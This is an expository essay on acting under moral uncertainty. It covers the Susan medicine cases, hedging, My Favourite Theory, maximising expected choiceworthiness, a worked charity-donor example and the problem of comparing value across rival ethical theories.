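# Acting Under Moral Uncertainty: Weighing Rival Ethical Theories and Hedging Between Them

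## What moral uncertainty is and what hedging means

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are true. Philosophers distinguish it from empirical uncertainty, which concerns ordinary matters of fact, such as what a drug does or how many people a policy will reach. Most hard decisions involve both. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask how a person should act when she has some confidence in several conflicting moral theories and must decide before she knows which is right.

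Frank Jackson devised the standard example of empirical uncertainty. In the version given in *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a doctor, Susan, has a patient, Greg, who has one of two conditions. She thinks them equally likely and cannot find out more. Two of her drugs each cure one condition completely but kill a patient who has the other. A third drug almost cures either condition. Susan has no doubts about what matters morally and is uncertain only about which condition Greg has. It seems plain that she should give him the third drug, even though she knows one of the other two would do him more good.

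Alice has £20, and could spend it on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what the money would do in either case, she may not know whether she is obliged to give it away. She does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and more research on malaria would not help her find out.

MacAskill and colleagues think that high confidence on disputed moral questions is usually a mistake, which is a reason for Alice not to simply make up her mind. Ethics is difficult, and equally thoughtful people disagree about it. People also tend to be overconfident. In psychological studies cited in the book, participants who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Those studies tested beliefs in other fields, and moral beliefs can't be checked against known answers,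 so we can only infer that the same overconfidence extends to ethics. Still, it would be surprising if ethics were the one field in which people judged their own reliability well.

### The basic terms

The agent faces a set of *options*, of which she must take exactly one. An option can be a single act, a whole plan, or a particular way of dividing a sum of money. She also has a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each of several theories. If the theories exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, her credences in them sum to 1. Real people's credences are rarely so exact, but MacAskill and colleagues hold that their account does not depend on the precise values.

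"Theory" here can mean a complete system such as utilitarianism, the view that one ought to produce as much total welfare as possible. It can also mean a position on a single disputed point, such as whether killing is worse than letting die.

*Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. An option is permissible on a theory if no available option is more choiceworthy on that theory, and wrong otherwise. *Appropriateness* depends on the agent's whole situation. One option is more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. What is appropriate for an agent can therefore differ from what the true theory requires, just as the sensible drug for Greg can differ from the drug that would cure him.

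### Where the debate came from

Catholic theologians debated a version of this problem in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that one ought to avoid an act with even a small probability of being wrong, while the more permissive Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The subject then received little attention until James Hudson's "Subjectivization in Ethics" (1989), which gave pleasure and self-realization as examples of values that obviously could not be compared. Edward Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, imagined an act that the most plausible theory modestly supports and a less plausible theory strongly condemns. He argued that one cannot meaningfully compare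 the strength of the support with the strength of the condemnation, and that the agent should follow the most defensible theory. Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), the first book-length treatment, instead advised maximising "expected moral rightness", as Andrew Sepielli (2006) puts it in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, likewise made the choice of a theory to act on depend on both how probable the theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. Sepielli defended a similar rule in 2009. When MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord published their book in 2020, they counted only one earlier modern book on the subject and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length.

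### Ordinal and interval scales

Gracely's objection is about measurement, and to state it exactly one has to know how much information a theory's numbers carry.

An *ordinal* moral theory ranks options but implies nothing about the distances between them. Suppose such a theory ranks option X best, Y second and Z worst, and someone records this as 50, 49 and 0. Any other numbers in the same order would represent the theory equally well, including the squares of these numbers, 2,500, 2,401 and 0. Many familiar moral views look ordinal at best. Common-sense morality treats some wrongs as worse than others, but it does not normally include claims like "murder is ten times as wrong as lying".

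An *interval-scale* theory also fixes the ratios between differences. On such a theory the figures 50, 49 and 0 mean that the gap between Y and Z is forty-nine times the gap between X and Y, and squaring them would destroy that information. What an interval scale survives is multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of any constant. Write CW for the original choiceworthiness numbers and let

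CW′ = k·CW + c, with k greater than 0.

For any two options the added constant drops out of the difference:

CW′(X) − CW′(Y) = k·[CW(X) − CW(Y)].

Every difference is now k times its old size. k also cancels when one difference is divided by another, so the ratios between differences stay the same. With k = 2 and c = 10, for example, 50, 49 and 0 become 110, 108 and 10. The gaps grow from 1 and 49 to 2 and 98, but the second is still 49 times the first. (A negative k would reverse the ranking.) Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way, and neither is more correct.

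Two interval-scale theories, T1 and T2, each have their own free choice of k and c. Someone can therefore multiply all of T1's numbers by a thousand without changing anything that is true on T1, but the stakes on T1 will then look a thousand times larger relative to those on T2. To rule this out, the two theories must be *unit-comparable*, which means that it makes sense to say the difference between two options on T1 is so many times the difference between two options on T2. Once that ratio is fixed, anyone who doubles T1's numbers has to double T2's too. Gracely in effect denies that theories with fundamentally different outlooks are unit-comparable.

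Two theories have *level comparability* if it makes sense to say that an option is more choiceworthy on T1 than some option, perhaps the same one, is on T2. Theories can be level-comparable without being unit-comparable. For example, a person might judge that a grave wrong on one theory is worse than a slight wrong on another but have no idea how much worse. When interval-scale theories are comparable in both ways, they share the same k and c.

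Unit comparability is enough for most of what follows. Several rules in this field score an option by its average choiceworthiness, weighting each theory by the agent's credence in it. Multiplying only T1's numbers by a constant can change how these averages rank the options, but adding a constant to all of T1's numbers raises every average by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Three things called hedging

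Hedging, in the broadest sense, means letting theories other than the most probable one affect the choice. Philosophers use the word for at least three different ways of doing this, and an argument for one need not support the others.

Hedging sometimes means *weighing stakes*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "moral hedging" for the idea that the size of a moral consideration matters as well as its probability. In its example, an agent has 49% credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and she can do something that would benefit a human being very slightly but do massive harm to members of that species. The act is probably right, but refraining seems wiser, because the act is terrible if the animals have moral standing, and refraining forgoes only a very slight benefit if they don't. An agent who refrains does exactly what is best on the less probable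 view, rather than compromising between the two views.

*Choosing a compromise option* is different. The standard illustration is a second case about Susan, which MacAskill and colleagues call "Susan and the Medicine II". Susan now has two dying patients with the same condition, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial of the drug, she survives with a disability, at half the welfare of full health. If Charlotte gets the whole vial, she recovers completely. If Susan splits the drug, both survive at slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan is certain that welfare adds up across individuals, but she divides her credence equally between the view that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and the view that it has the same value as a human's. The table gives the total welfare that counts on each view.

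| Option | Chimpanzee welfare has no value (credence 0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare has full value (credence 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50: permissible | 50: extremely wrong |
| Split the drug | 49: slightly wrong | 98: slightly wrong |
| All to Charlotte | 0: extremely wrong | 100: permissible |

Splitting the drug seems the appropriate choice to most people who consider the case, even though Susan knows it is slightly wrong on both theories. By splitting it, she gives up 1 unit of value on one theory or 2 on the other, whereas giving the whole vial to either patient risks losing 50 or more.

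Susan can reach this verdict by weighing the stakes, without being averse to risk, because the credence-weighted average is 73.5 for splitting the drug and 50 for each alternative. Splitting wins because part of the vial gives Anne nearly all the benefit she can get from the drug. If no option were nearly best on both theories, Susan would have no compromise to choose.

The case also shows why we need a separate notion of appropriateness. If "ought" had only one sense, Susan could not conclude that she ought to split the drug without contradicting both of the theories she takes seriously. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, reject this notion. On their view, called externalism, what Susan ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her grasp of the non-moral facts, and her moral doubts are irrelevant. Weatherson objects that a good person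 cares about the patients, and that acting on one's credences about rightness shows a fetish for rightness as such.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care about both, and they extend the story. Susan knows that she will reflect on the matter for a long time, and for $5 she can get a letter from her future self explaining what she came to think and why. Surely she should buy it before she acts. But on either theory, buying the letter and then doing the right thing is worse than doing the right thing straight away and keeping the $5, so an externalist cannot easily explain why the letter is worth having. The story has to include amnesia that wipes out whatever Susan learned, because otherwise the letter could have side benefits. Intuitions about such a contrived case deserve only limited trust. The simpler point, that giving either patient the whole vial would be reckless,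 seems stronger.

Finally, hedging can mean *diversifying resources* by dividing money or effort between projects that different theories favour, as an investor spreads savings over several funds. Many people find this natural, but their instincts about splitting are not always sound. Harry Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, cites research in which savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, while otherwise similar savers offered four stock funds and one bond fund put four-fifths into stocks. They seem to spread money evenly over whatever is on the list out of habit. Lloyd doubts that this habit is at work in the moral case, where his own intuition in favour of dividing the money holds up much better on reflection.

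### The donor case

Lloyd calls his moral case "Distribution". An investment banker plans to give most of her lifetime earnings to charity. She has 60% credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of the money, and 40% credence in a theory on which charities that benefit future generations are by far the best. On each theory, the other's best option is second best. She knows exactly what her donations would achieve, and the two theories have the same implications for everything else in her life.

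The discussion from here on uses a simpler version of this case. A donor has credence 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2, and a fixed sum to give to charities A and B. Giving the whole sum to A is worth 10 on T1 and 0 on T2, and giving it all to B is worth 0 on T1 and 10 on T2. Value is proportional to money, so giving a share x to A and the rest to B is worth 10x on T1 and 10(1 − x) on T2. The theories are unit-comparable, and a difference of 10 on one is as large as a difference of 10 on the other.

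The numbers are illustrative, but they can be derived from Lloyd's own worked example, and the zeros do not mean that either charity is worthless. In that example, a dollar does five times as much good at the favoured charity as at the other, and the donor's gift is worth between 100 and 500 on each theory, depending on how she divides it. Subtracting 100 from every value and dividing by 40 gives exactly the numbers in the donor case. An interval scale allows both operations, and using the same divisor for both theories preserves the comparison between them.

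If the donor divides her money equally, the gift is worth 5 whichever theory is true. That is only half of the best available on either theory, whereas Susan's split came within a fiftieth of the best on both. Lloyd favours dividing the money in proportion to credence, which makes the gift worth 6 on T1 and 4 on T2. Weighing stakes alone gives the donor no reason to divide, since the credence-weighted average is 6 if everything goes to A, 4 if everything goes to B, and in between for every mixture.

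## From the most probable theory to expected choiceworthiness

### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

Externalists believe that an agent's moral doubts have no bearing on what she ought to do. If they are right, weighing rival theories is pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two arguments for this view besides Weatherson's charge of fetishism. Elizabeth Harman argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she denies that it does. Brian Hedden argues that any rule sensitive to moral beliefs must compare value across theories, and that nobody can solve the problem of how to do this.

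Neither argument settles the matter. Harman's is about blame, but MacAskill and Ord (2018) point out in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that most philosophers in the field treat appropriateness as a matter of rationality, not as a kind of moral duty. A slaveholder who sincerely thinks slavery permissible may act consistently with his beliefs and still deserve blame. Hedden's argument, even if it succeeds, doesn't apply to rules that need no comparisons, such as following the most probable theory.

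The positive case against externalism starts from conscientiousness. True moral principles are hard to discover, and people have to act on the beliefs they have. There seems to be some merit in doing what one believes is right, whether or not the belief is true. Externalists can reply with the example of Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to return his friend Jim, an escaped slave, to his owner, but doesn't because of their friendship. Many readers admire him for that. If acting against one's moral beliefs can be admirable, conscientiousness alone can't show that those beliefs bear on what one ought to do.

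Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* gives an argument that does not depend on whom we admire. An angel who understands perfectly what is good and never lies brings Heloise a box and promises that something very good will happen if she opens it. Heloise can tell from the squeal inside that the box holds one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She divides her credence equally between two theories of value. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, these values are swapped. Since the angel is reliable, the box must hold an azzip if Theory A is true and a buzzip if Theory B is true, so Heloise thinks the two creatures are equally likely.

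Obviously she should open the box. But suppose that Theory A is in fact true. An externalist who maximises expected value takes the values from Theory A and the probabilities from Heloise's beliefs about what is in the box, and the result is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5.

Leaving the box shut is worth 0, so on this calculation Heloise ought to leave it shut, even though she knows that opening it is better whichever theory is true. Now suppose that an equally honest and well-informed devil brings the box instead, and promises that something very bad will happen if she opens it. Heloise still thinks the two creatures equally likely, so the calculation is the same. An externalist rule depends on no facts about Heloise except her empirical credences, which are the same for both boxes. It must therefore give the same verdict on both, and one of those verdicts will be wrong. Making the rule more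 risk-averse would not help.

The externalist's best response is to appeal to fetishism again. As far as Heloise can tell, either box may well cause a lot of suffering, and perhaps a decent person should care about that and not about bare goodness. Podgorski answers that cases like Huck's show at most that moral beliefs are not the only proper motive, not that they are irrelevant. Besides, we can choose two false theories on which suffering doesn't matter. Compassion would then give Heloise no guidance, but she would still know that she ought to open the angel's box.

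Beliefs about facts often depend on beliefs about value, even outside fanciful examples like azzips. Podgorski imagines a wise friend, Ulrikke, who spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever cause she judges worthiest. Someone who trusts her judgement and comes to think that relieving poverty matters most should expect to find her at the homeless shelter.

### Following the most probable theory

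If moral beliefs do matter, the simplest way to take them into account is to act on the theory that seems most likely to be true. Under this rule, called *My Favourite Theory*, an option is appropriate if and only if it is permissible on the theory in which the agent has most credence. Gracely recommended it, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined version in 2014.

Their refinements deal with two defects that MacAskill and Ord regard as fixable. First, theories can tie for the highest credence. Suppose John divides his credence equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either whenever he likes, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Second, the simple rule violates dominance, the principle that an option is more appropriate if it is better on some theories and worse on none. Suppose an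 agent has 60% credence in a theory that permits both A and B, and 40% in a theory that permits only A. The simple rule allows her to choose B, even though A carries no moral risk.

When theories are tied for most probable, Gustafsson and Torpman bar an agent from following one that she has violated more recently than the others. John violated the pro-choice view on Wednesday, so he cannot switch to it on Thursday. If the most probable theory ranks the options equally, the agent follows the next most probable theory, and so on down the list. These changes make the rule more complicated but remove its strange verdicts in these cases.

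It is much harder to say what counts as one theory, and the verdict of My Favourite Theory can depend on the answer. Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain and implies that she should kill, and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids it. Under My Favourite Theory, she ought to kill. She then learns that hedonistic utilitarianism has two subtly different forms, and finds that she has 30% credence in each. Both imply that she should kill, so she still thinks killing is 60% likely to be right. But the non-consequentialist theory is now her favourite, at 40%, so she ought not to kill. Similarly, if the donor with credence 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2 discovers that T1 has two equally plausible versions, both favouring charity A, then under My Favourite Theory she ought to move her entire gift to charity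 B.

To avoid this, a defender of the rule needs a non-arbitrary way of counting theories. Gustafsson and Torpman propose treating two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain that she will never face a situation in which they differ in what they prescribe.

That test is definite, but few people can be certain that a small difference between two theories will never matter in their lives. So the test tends to split a person's moral outlook into many theories, each with very little credence. MacAskill and Ord illustrate this with Tracy, who can allocate resources to produce either a larger total benefit, distributed unequally, or a slightly smaller one, distributed equally. She is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but she doesn't know exactly how much more. She has 1% credence in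 each of 98 prioritarian theories, which differ only in a few very rare cases, and 2% in utilitarianism. All 98 favour the equal distribution, but utilitarianism is the most probable theory, so under the refined rule Tracy ought to choose the unequal distribution, which she is 98% sure is wrong.

A looser test could count all the prioritarian theories as one, but then we have to decide how much two theories can differ before they count as separate. Gustafsson and Torpman set out to answer that question. Gustafsson himself gave up the rule in 2022 for a different reason concerning sequences of choices.

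### Following the option most likely to be right

Tracy's case suggests adding up the credence in the theories that support each option instead. Under *My Favourite Option*, an option is appropriate if and only if no other option is more likely to be permissible. Tracy should then choose the equal distribution, because she has 98% credence that it is permissible. Splitting utilitarianism in two doesn't change which option is appropriate for Sophie.

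Unfortunately, the verdict now depends on how we count options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to reveal a patient's secret. She has 0.35 credence in a theory on which she must tell the police, 0.25 in a theory on which she must tell the family, and 0.4 in a theory on which she must keep quiet. If we count revealing the secret as one option, it is the most likely to be right, with probability 0.6. If we count telling the police and telling the family as separate options, keeping quiet is the most likely to be right, with probability 0.4.

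The rule can also make an agent's choices cyclical. MacAskill and Ord describe Ursula, who has almost equal credence in three theories that assign values to four options as follows.

| Theory (credence) | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (33%) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| T2 (33%) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| T3 (34%) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Ursula has A, and someone offers to trade her B for it. B is better on T2 and T3, so it is 67% likely to be right, and she accepts. She then trades B for C, which is better on T1 and T2, and C for A′, which is better on T1 and T3. But A′ is worse than A on all three theories, and further trades like these could leave her with something even worse.

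Ursula could avoid this outcome by looking ahead. If she knows that she will later give up C for A′, she can see that taking C in place of B means taking A′ in place of B, and refuse. But according to MacAskill and Ord, Włodek Rabinowicz has shown that foresight does not protect the agent in more complicated cases. My Favourite Option goes wrong because it uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options and ignores how much better one option is than another.

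That omission causes trouble even in a single choice between two acts. Suppose an agent can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. She has 51% credence that there is no moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, in which case holding back is slightly wrong. She has 49% credence that the difference is important, in which case intervening is gravely wrong. On both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she ought to intervene because that is marginally more likely to be right, but doing so seems reckless.

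The case of Susan's two patients illustrates the same point. On either rule, she may give the whole vial to Anne or the whole vial to Charlotte, but she may not split it, because splitting is slightly wrong on both theories. Any rule that always selects an option that is best on some theory will fail here in the same way. Accepting a theory means aiming to do what it recommends, and Susan shouldn't accept either of hers. MacAskill and Ord therefore conclude that Ross was mistaken to ask which theories an agent should accept.

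### The rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and Ord's alternative takes account of both credence and stakes. Suppose the agent has credences p₁, …, pₙ in theories T₁, …, Tₙ, and write CWᵢ(a) for the choiceworthiness of option a on theory Tᵢ. The expected choiceworthiness of a is

EC(a) = p₁·CW₁(a) + … + pₙ·CWₙ(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ·CWᵢ(a).

*Maximising expected choiceworthiness* (MEC) is the rule that an option is appropriate if and only if no other option has a higher expected choiceworthiness (EC). MacAskill and Ord defend it only for interval-scale theories that are unit-comparable. EC has no meaning when theories are only ordinal or their units can't be compared.

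In the case about doing and allowing harm, suppose holding back is worth 0 on both views, and intervening is worth +1 on the likelier view and −100 on the other. The EC of intervening is then 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × (−100) = −48.49, so the agent should hold back. If Ursula's theories share a scale, her options A, B, C and A′ have averages of 3.00, 2.68, 2.32 and 2.00, so she would keep A from the start. Ranking options by their averages can't produce a cycle, and the ranking doesn't depend on how finely the theories are divided. If the donor's T1 splits into two versions with credence 0.3 each, giving everything to A still scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.

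MEC can favour an option that is probably wrong. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who has 0.4 credence in an impartial theory on which giving the money to an anti-malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to her family is worth 10. She has 0.6 credence in a theory on which the charity is worth 40 and the family 60. The charity has an EC of 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family has an EC of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. Under MEC she should therefore give to the charity, though she thinks it more likely than not that she ought to help her family. This result depends on the value of 1,000, and on whether it is measured on the same scale as the 60.

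Most real decisions involve empirical uncertainty as well. Van de Poel (2025) gives the example of lockdowns, where governments did not know what the exact effects on the economy and on mental health would be, and also had to decide how much individual liberty should count against the general good. To allow for both kinds of uncertainty, let s stand for a possible state of the world. The formula becomes

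EC(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ · Σₛ P(s | a, Tᵢ)·CWᵢ(a, s),

where P(s | a, Tᵢ) is the agent's credence that the world is in state s, supposing that she chooses a and that Tᵢ is true. The inner sum is an ordinary expected value, worked out separately for each theory. The outer sum averages these values over the theories.

Suppose charity A's project succeeds with probability q and otherwise achieves nothing, while charity B's project is certain to succeed. Giving everything to A now has an EC of 0.6 × 10q = 6q, and giving everything to B still has an EC of 4, so A is better only if q is greater than two-thirds. The donor therefore has to trade off her confidence in the moral theory against her confidence in the project, and the formula treats both the same way, as probabilities to be multiplied.

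The formula includes "supposing that Tᵢ is true" to handle cases like Heloise's. Podgorski shows that the usual version of MEC, which uses the same empirical credences for every theory, gives −0.5 for opening the angel's box and −0.5 for opening the devil's. My Favourite Theory has the same fault, so his cases count against most rules in the field, not only externalism. But a rule that uses moral credences is easy to repair by evaluating each theory with the empirical credences we would have if it were true. If Theory A is true, the angel's box certainly holds an azzip, and if Theory B is true, it certainly holds a buzzip, so opening it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Opening the devil's box scores −2. Externalists can't make the same repair because their rules don't use moral credences. When moral and empirical beliefs are independent, as they usually are, the repaired formula and the usual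 one agree.

### Whether moral doubt is like other doubt

Counterexamples to its rivals don't show that MEC is correct, but MacAskill and Ord also argue for it directly. They claim that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other uncertainty. We don't use separate theories of rational choice for uncertainty about biology, politics and the weather, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality. Since expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under empirical uncertainty, MEC should be the standard account under moral uncertainty. If some risk-averse theory turns out to be right for empirical uncertainty, however, they would adopt its moral counterpart instead.

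MacAskill and Ord argue that we can act on probabilities even about necessary truths, which moral truths presumably are, if there are any. The chance that utilitarianism is true is either 0 or 1, unlike the chance that a coin lands heads. But the same goes for the chance that the thousandth digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't worked out that digit should still have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, and should be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is. An externalist can accept all this, however, since the digits of π are not a moral matter.

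A harder case for the externalist is a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is empirical, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which attributes make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt call for different treatment, what she should do may depend on which kind she has, and it could be worth a great deal of effort to find out before deciding. MacAskill and Ord find this bizarre, and it does seem so. The case is also much more lifelike than Heloise's, because ordinary people seldom sort their doubts in this way.

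Weatherson challenges the analogy with a case about prudence, where only the agent's own good is at stake. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows that the art will be beautiful and that he won't enjoy it, but he thinks there is a small chance that appreciating beauty is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he goes straight home, although going to the gallery appears to dominate. MacAskill and Ord reply that going to the gallery has a downside, because Bob would spend a dull hour there. If he instead had two equally long routes home, and one passed some great architecture, it seems that he should take that one.

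They add the case of Rebecca, who is unsure whether a good life consists in pleasure or in self-realization, and who can choose a life that offers very nearly the maximum of both. Surely she should choose it. Hudson thought these two values obviously incomparable, but people do seem able to weigh even these against each other when the case is extreme enough.

Makins accepts the analogy, which he calls the "Analogical View", but argues that MEC is a poor version of it for three reasons. First, many moral codes assign no numbers. The Ten Commandments, for example, neither put a value on keeping the Sabbath nor rank it against not coveting. Second, even theories that do supply numbers don't fix a common scale. Third, a theory that almost nobody believes can determine what MEC recommends if it assigns large enough stakes. He thinks all three problems have the same source. Expected utility theory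 concerns instrumental rationality, or how a person can best achieve her own ends, so it uses the strength of her preferences. MEC has the same form but takes its numbers from moral theories.

To repair the formula, Makins replaces only CWᵢ(a), using d(a | Tᵢ) instead, which measures how much the agent would desire option a, all things considered, on the supposition that Tᵢ is true. A person can suppose that the ninth commandment is binding and notice how much she would then want to avoid lying, even though the commandment assigns no numerical values. Because all these desires are hers, they are on one scale. Some philosophers doubt that we can compare desires across different suppositions, but Makins answers that people do so whenever they find the beach more desirable if it is sunny than if it rains. The agent also need not care as much about a theory's stakes as the theory demands.

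This makes the advice to his own lottery winner much more permissive. Suppose that even if she were convinced of the impartial theory, her desire for the gift to charity would be only 30 instead of 1,000, with the other numbers unchanged. The charity then scores 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 36 against 40 for the family, so she keeps the money for her family. Makins accepts this result because he holds that instrumental rationality does not require any particular degree of moral commitment, and that such a person may deserve moral criticism without being irrational.

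His account is plausible as a theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how Alice can satisfy whatever moral commitment she happens to have. But Alice wants to know whether she may spend £20 on a meal, which is a question about appropriateness, or what a rational and morally conscientious person would prefer. If she is fully conscientious, her desires on the supposition that a theory is true should match what would then be at stake. She therefore still faces the problem of intertheoretic comparison, because she has to work out how strongly to desire the bed nets on one theory compared with the meal on another.

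Côté (2023) raises a more radical challenge in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, which presents impossibility results according to which expected choiceworthiness is undefined on reasonable and extremely minimal definitions of a moral theory. The donor's calculation still works, because a weighted average of two finite numbers always exists, but the results threaten the attempt to extend MEC to an agent who takes seriously everything that might count as a moral theory. They don't support MEC's rivals, because Côté also concludes that *any* theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty, including My Favourite Theory, must have pathological results.

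### Whether the rule demands too much

Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries are obliged to give away a large part of their income to relieve extreme poverty, and that not giving is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Many people reject this argument, but they can hardly be certain that it fails. Everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible. So giving seems to dominate keeping the money, since it is better if Singer is right and no worse if he is wrong. Some critics conclude that something must be wrong with dominance, and therefore with MEC.

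MacAskill and Ord reply, first, that the objection counts the same consideration twice. If a moral theory seems too demanding, that is a reason to have less credence in it. An agent who has already lowered her credence for that reason should not also reject the decision rule for taking her remaining credence into account.

They also reply that giving does not dominate. Someone who rejects Singer's argument should have some credence that, all things considered, she ought to spend the money on herself or on her family and friends, and on that view giving is slightly wrong. Let r be the ratio of the stakes if Singer is right to the stakes if this opposing view is right. If she has credence p in Singer's view and 1 − p in the opposing view, MEC favours giving when p·r > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/(1 + r).

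To estimate r, they start from $3,400, which was then roughly the cost of doing as much good as saving a child's life. On the common-sense view, it is wrong to let a child drown to save that amount. They think it would still be wrong on this view if the $3,400 bought only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the death, which suggests that r is at least 10. At a one-in-a-hundred chance, the intuition is less certain, so r may be less than 100. The threshold for p is therefore between about 1% and about 9%.

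This argument is very rough, as they say, but it shows that a minute credence in Singer's view isn't enough. It doesn't settle whether MEC is undemanding, since a 10% credence in a famous argument that many philosophers accept is not excessive. Many people also think that giving is supererogatory, meaning good but not required. MacAskill and Ord suggest that if there is more reason to do the supererogatory act, we should count it as more choiceworthy, even though both acts are permissible. A theory that leaves Alice free to buy her meal may then still add to the case for the bed nets. MEC will be demanding for many people, and their best defence is to find good reasons to have very little credence in Singer's view.

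### What the donor should do

MEC has the donor give everything to A, as the averages of 6 for A and 4 for B already implied. If she gives a share x of her money to A and the rest to B, then

EC(x) = 0.6 × 10x + 0.4 × 10(1 − x) = 4 + 2x.

Every pound she moves from B to A gains 0.6 units for every 0.4 it loses, however many she has already moved. She should still give everything to A if her credence in T1 were only 0.51. At exactly 0.5, every division would be equally good. Just below that, she should give everything to B, so a very small change in her credence can redirect the whole sum.

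This follows from the assumption that value is proportional to money. Suppose instead that each charity does less good with each further pound, so that a share x is worth 10√x on T1 when it goes to A, and the remainder is worth 10√(1 − x) on T2 when it goes to B. Then

EC(x) = 6√x + 4√(1 − x).

At the best division, moving a little money either way gains nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives 3/√x = 2/√(1 − x), so (1 − x)/x = 4/9 and x = 9/13, or about 69%.

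| Share given to A | EC if value is proportional to money | EC with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 69% | 5.38 | 7.21 |
| 60% | 5.20 | 7.18 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 7.07 |
| 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With square-root returns, an equal division is better than giving everything to A. The best division is better still, and is not quite proportional to her credences, which would put 60% in A. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she would still give everything to A, because that is the best option on T1 and no mixture is best on either theory.

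Diminishing returns don't always lead to a split. With T1 weighted at 0.6 and T2 at 0.4, the donor should move some money to B only if the last pound at A does less than two-thirds as much good on T1 as the first pound at B does on T2. With square-root returns that is bound to happen, because the first pound does so much good. But a private donor's gift is usually small beside a charity's budget, so her last pound will do nearly as much good as her first. A large foundation, though, could well exhaust the best opportunities at A.

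## Comparing value across theories

Under MEC, the donor should give everything to charity A, but only if a difference of 10 on T1 is as large as a difference of 10 on T2. Suppose we multiply all of T2's numbers by 10. T2's ranking stays the same. But giving everything to B now has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.4 × 100 = 40 instead of 4, while giving everything to A still scores 6, so the donor should now give everything to B.

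If we multiply T2's numbers by k, B scores 4k against 6 for A, so B comes out ahead when k exceeds 1.5. The donor can't work out k from her credences or from either theory alone. She needs some fact about how the two theories compare, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one.

### The case for scepticism

The numbers a theory assigns to outcomes can be derived from how it ranks gambles. Suppose that, on some form of utilitarianism, saving one person for certain is as choiceworthy as a 50% chance of saving two people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Then the step in value from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from saving one to saving two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking of all such gambles yields a complete interval scale if it satisfies certain axioms. But each ranking comes from a single theory, so it doesn't determine how large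 a step is compared with a step on another theory.

Killing one person to save fifty is wrong according to a theory of rights, while refusing to do so is wrong according to utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues admit that there is no intuitive answer as to under which theory the stakes are higher. Other philosophers besides Gracely have despaired of such comparisons. Derek Parfit called the problem "fatal" to accounts of decision-making under moral uncertainty, and John Broome called it "devastating".

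Hedden argues that even natural comparisons have absurd results. Suppose an agent is unsure whether total happiness or average happiness matters, and a unit of one is worth the same as a unit of the other. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If the average starts at 1 unit, the total rises from 6 billion units to 12 billion, while the average falls by half a unit. The gain on the total view is 12 billion times the loss on the average view, so under MEC the agent should adopt the policy unless her credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion. Hedden argues that choosing a different unit won't help, because for a given fall in average happiness, the agent will still follow the average view when the increase in population is small and the total view when it is large.

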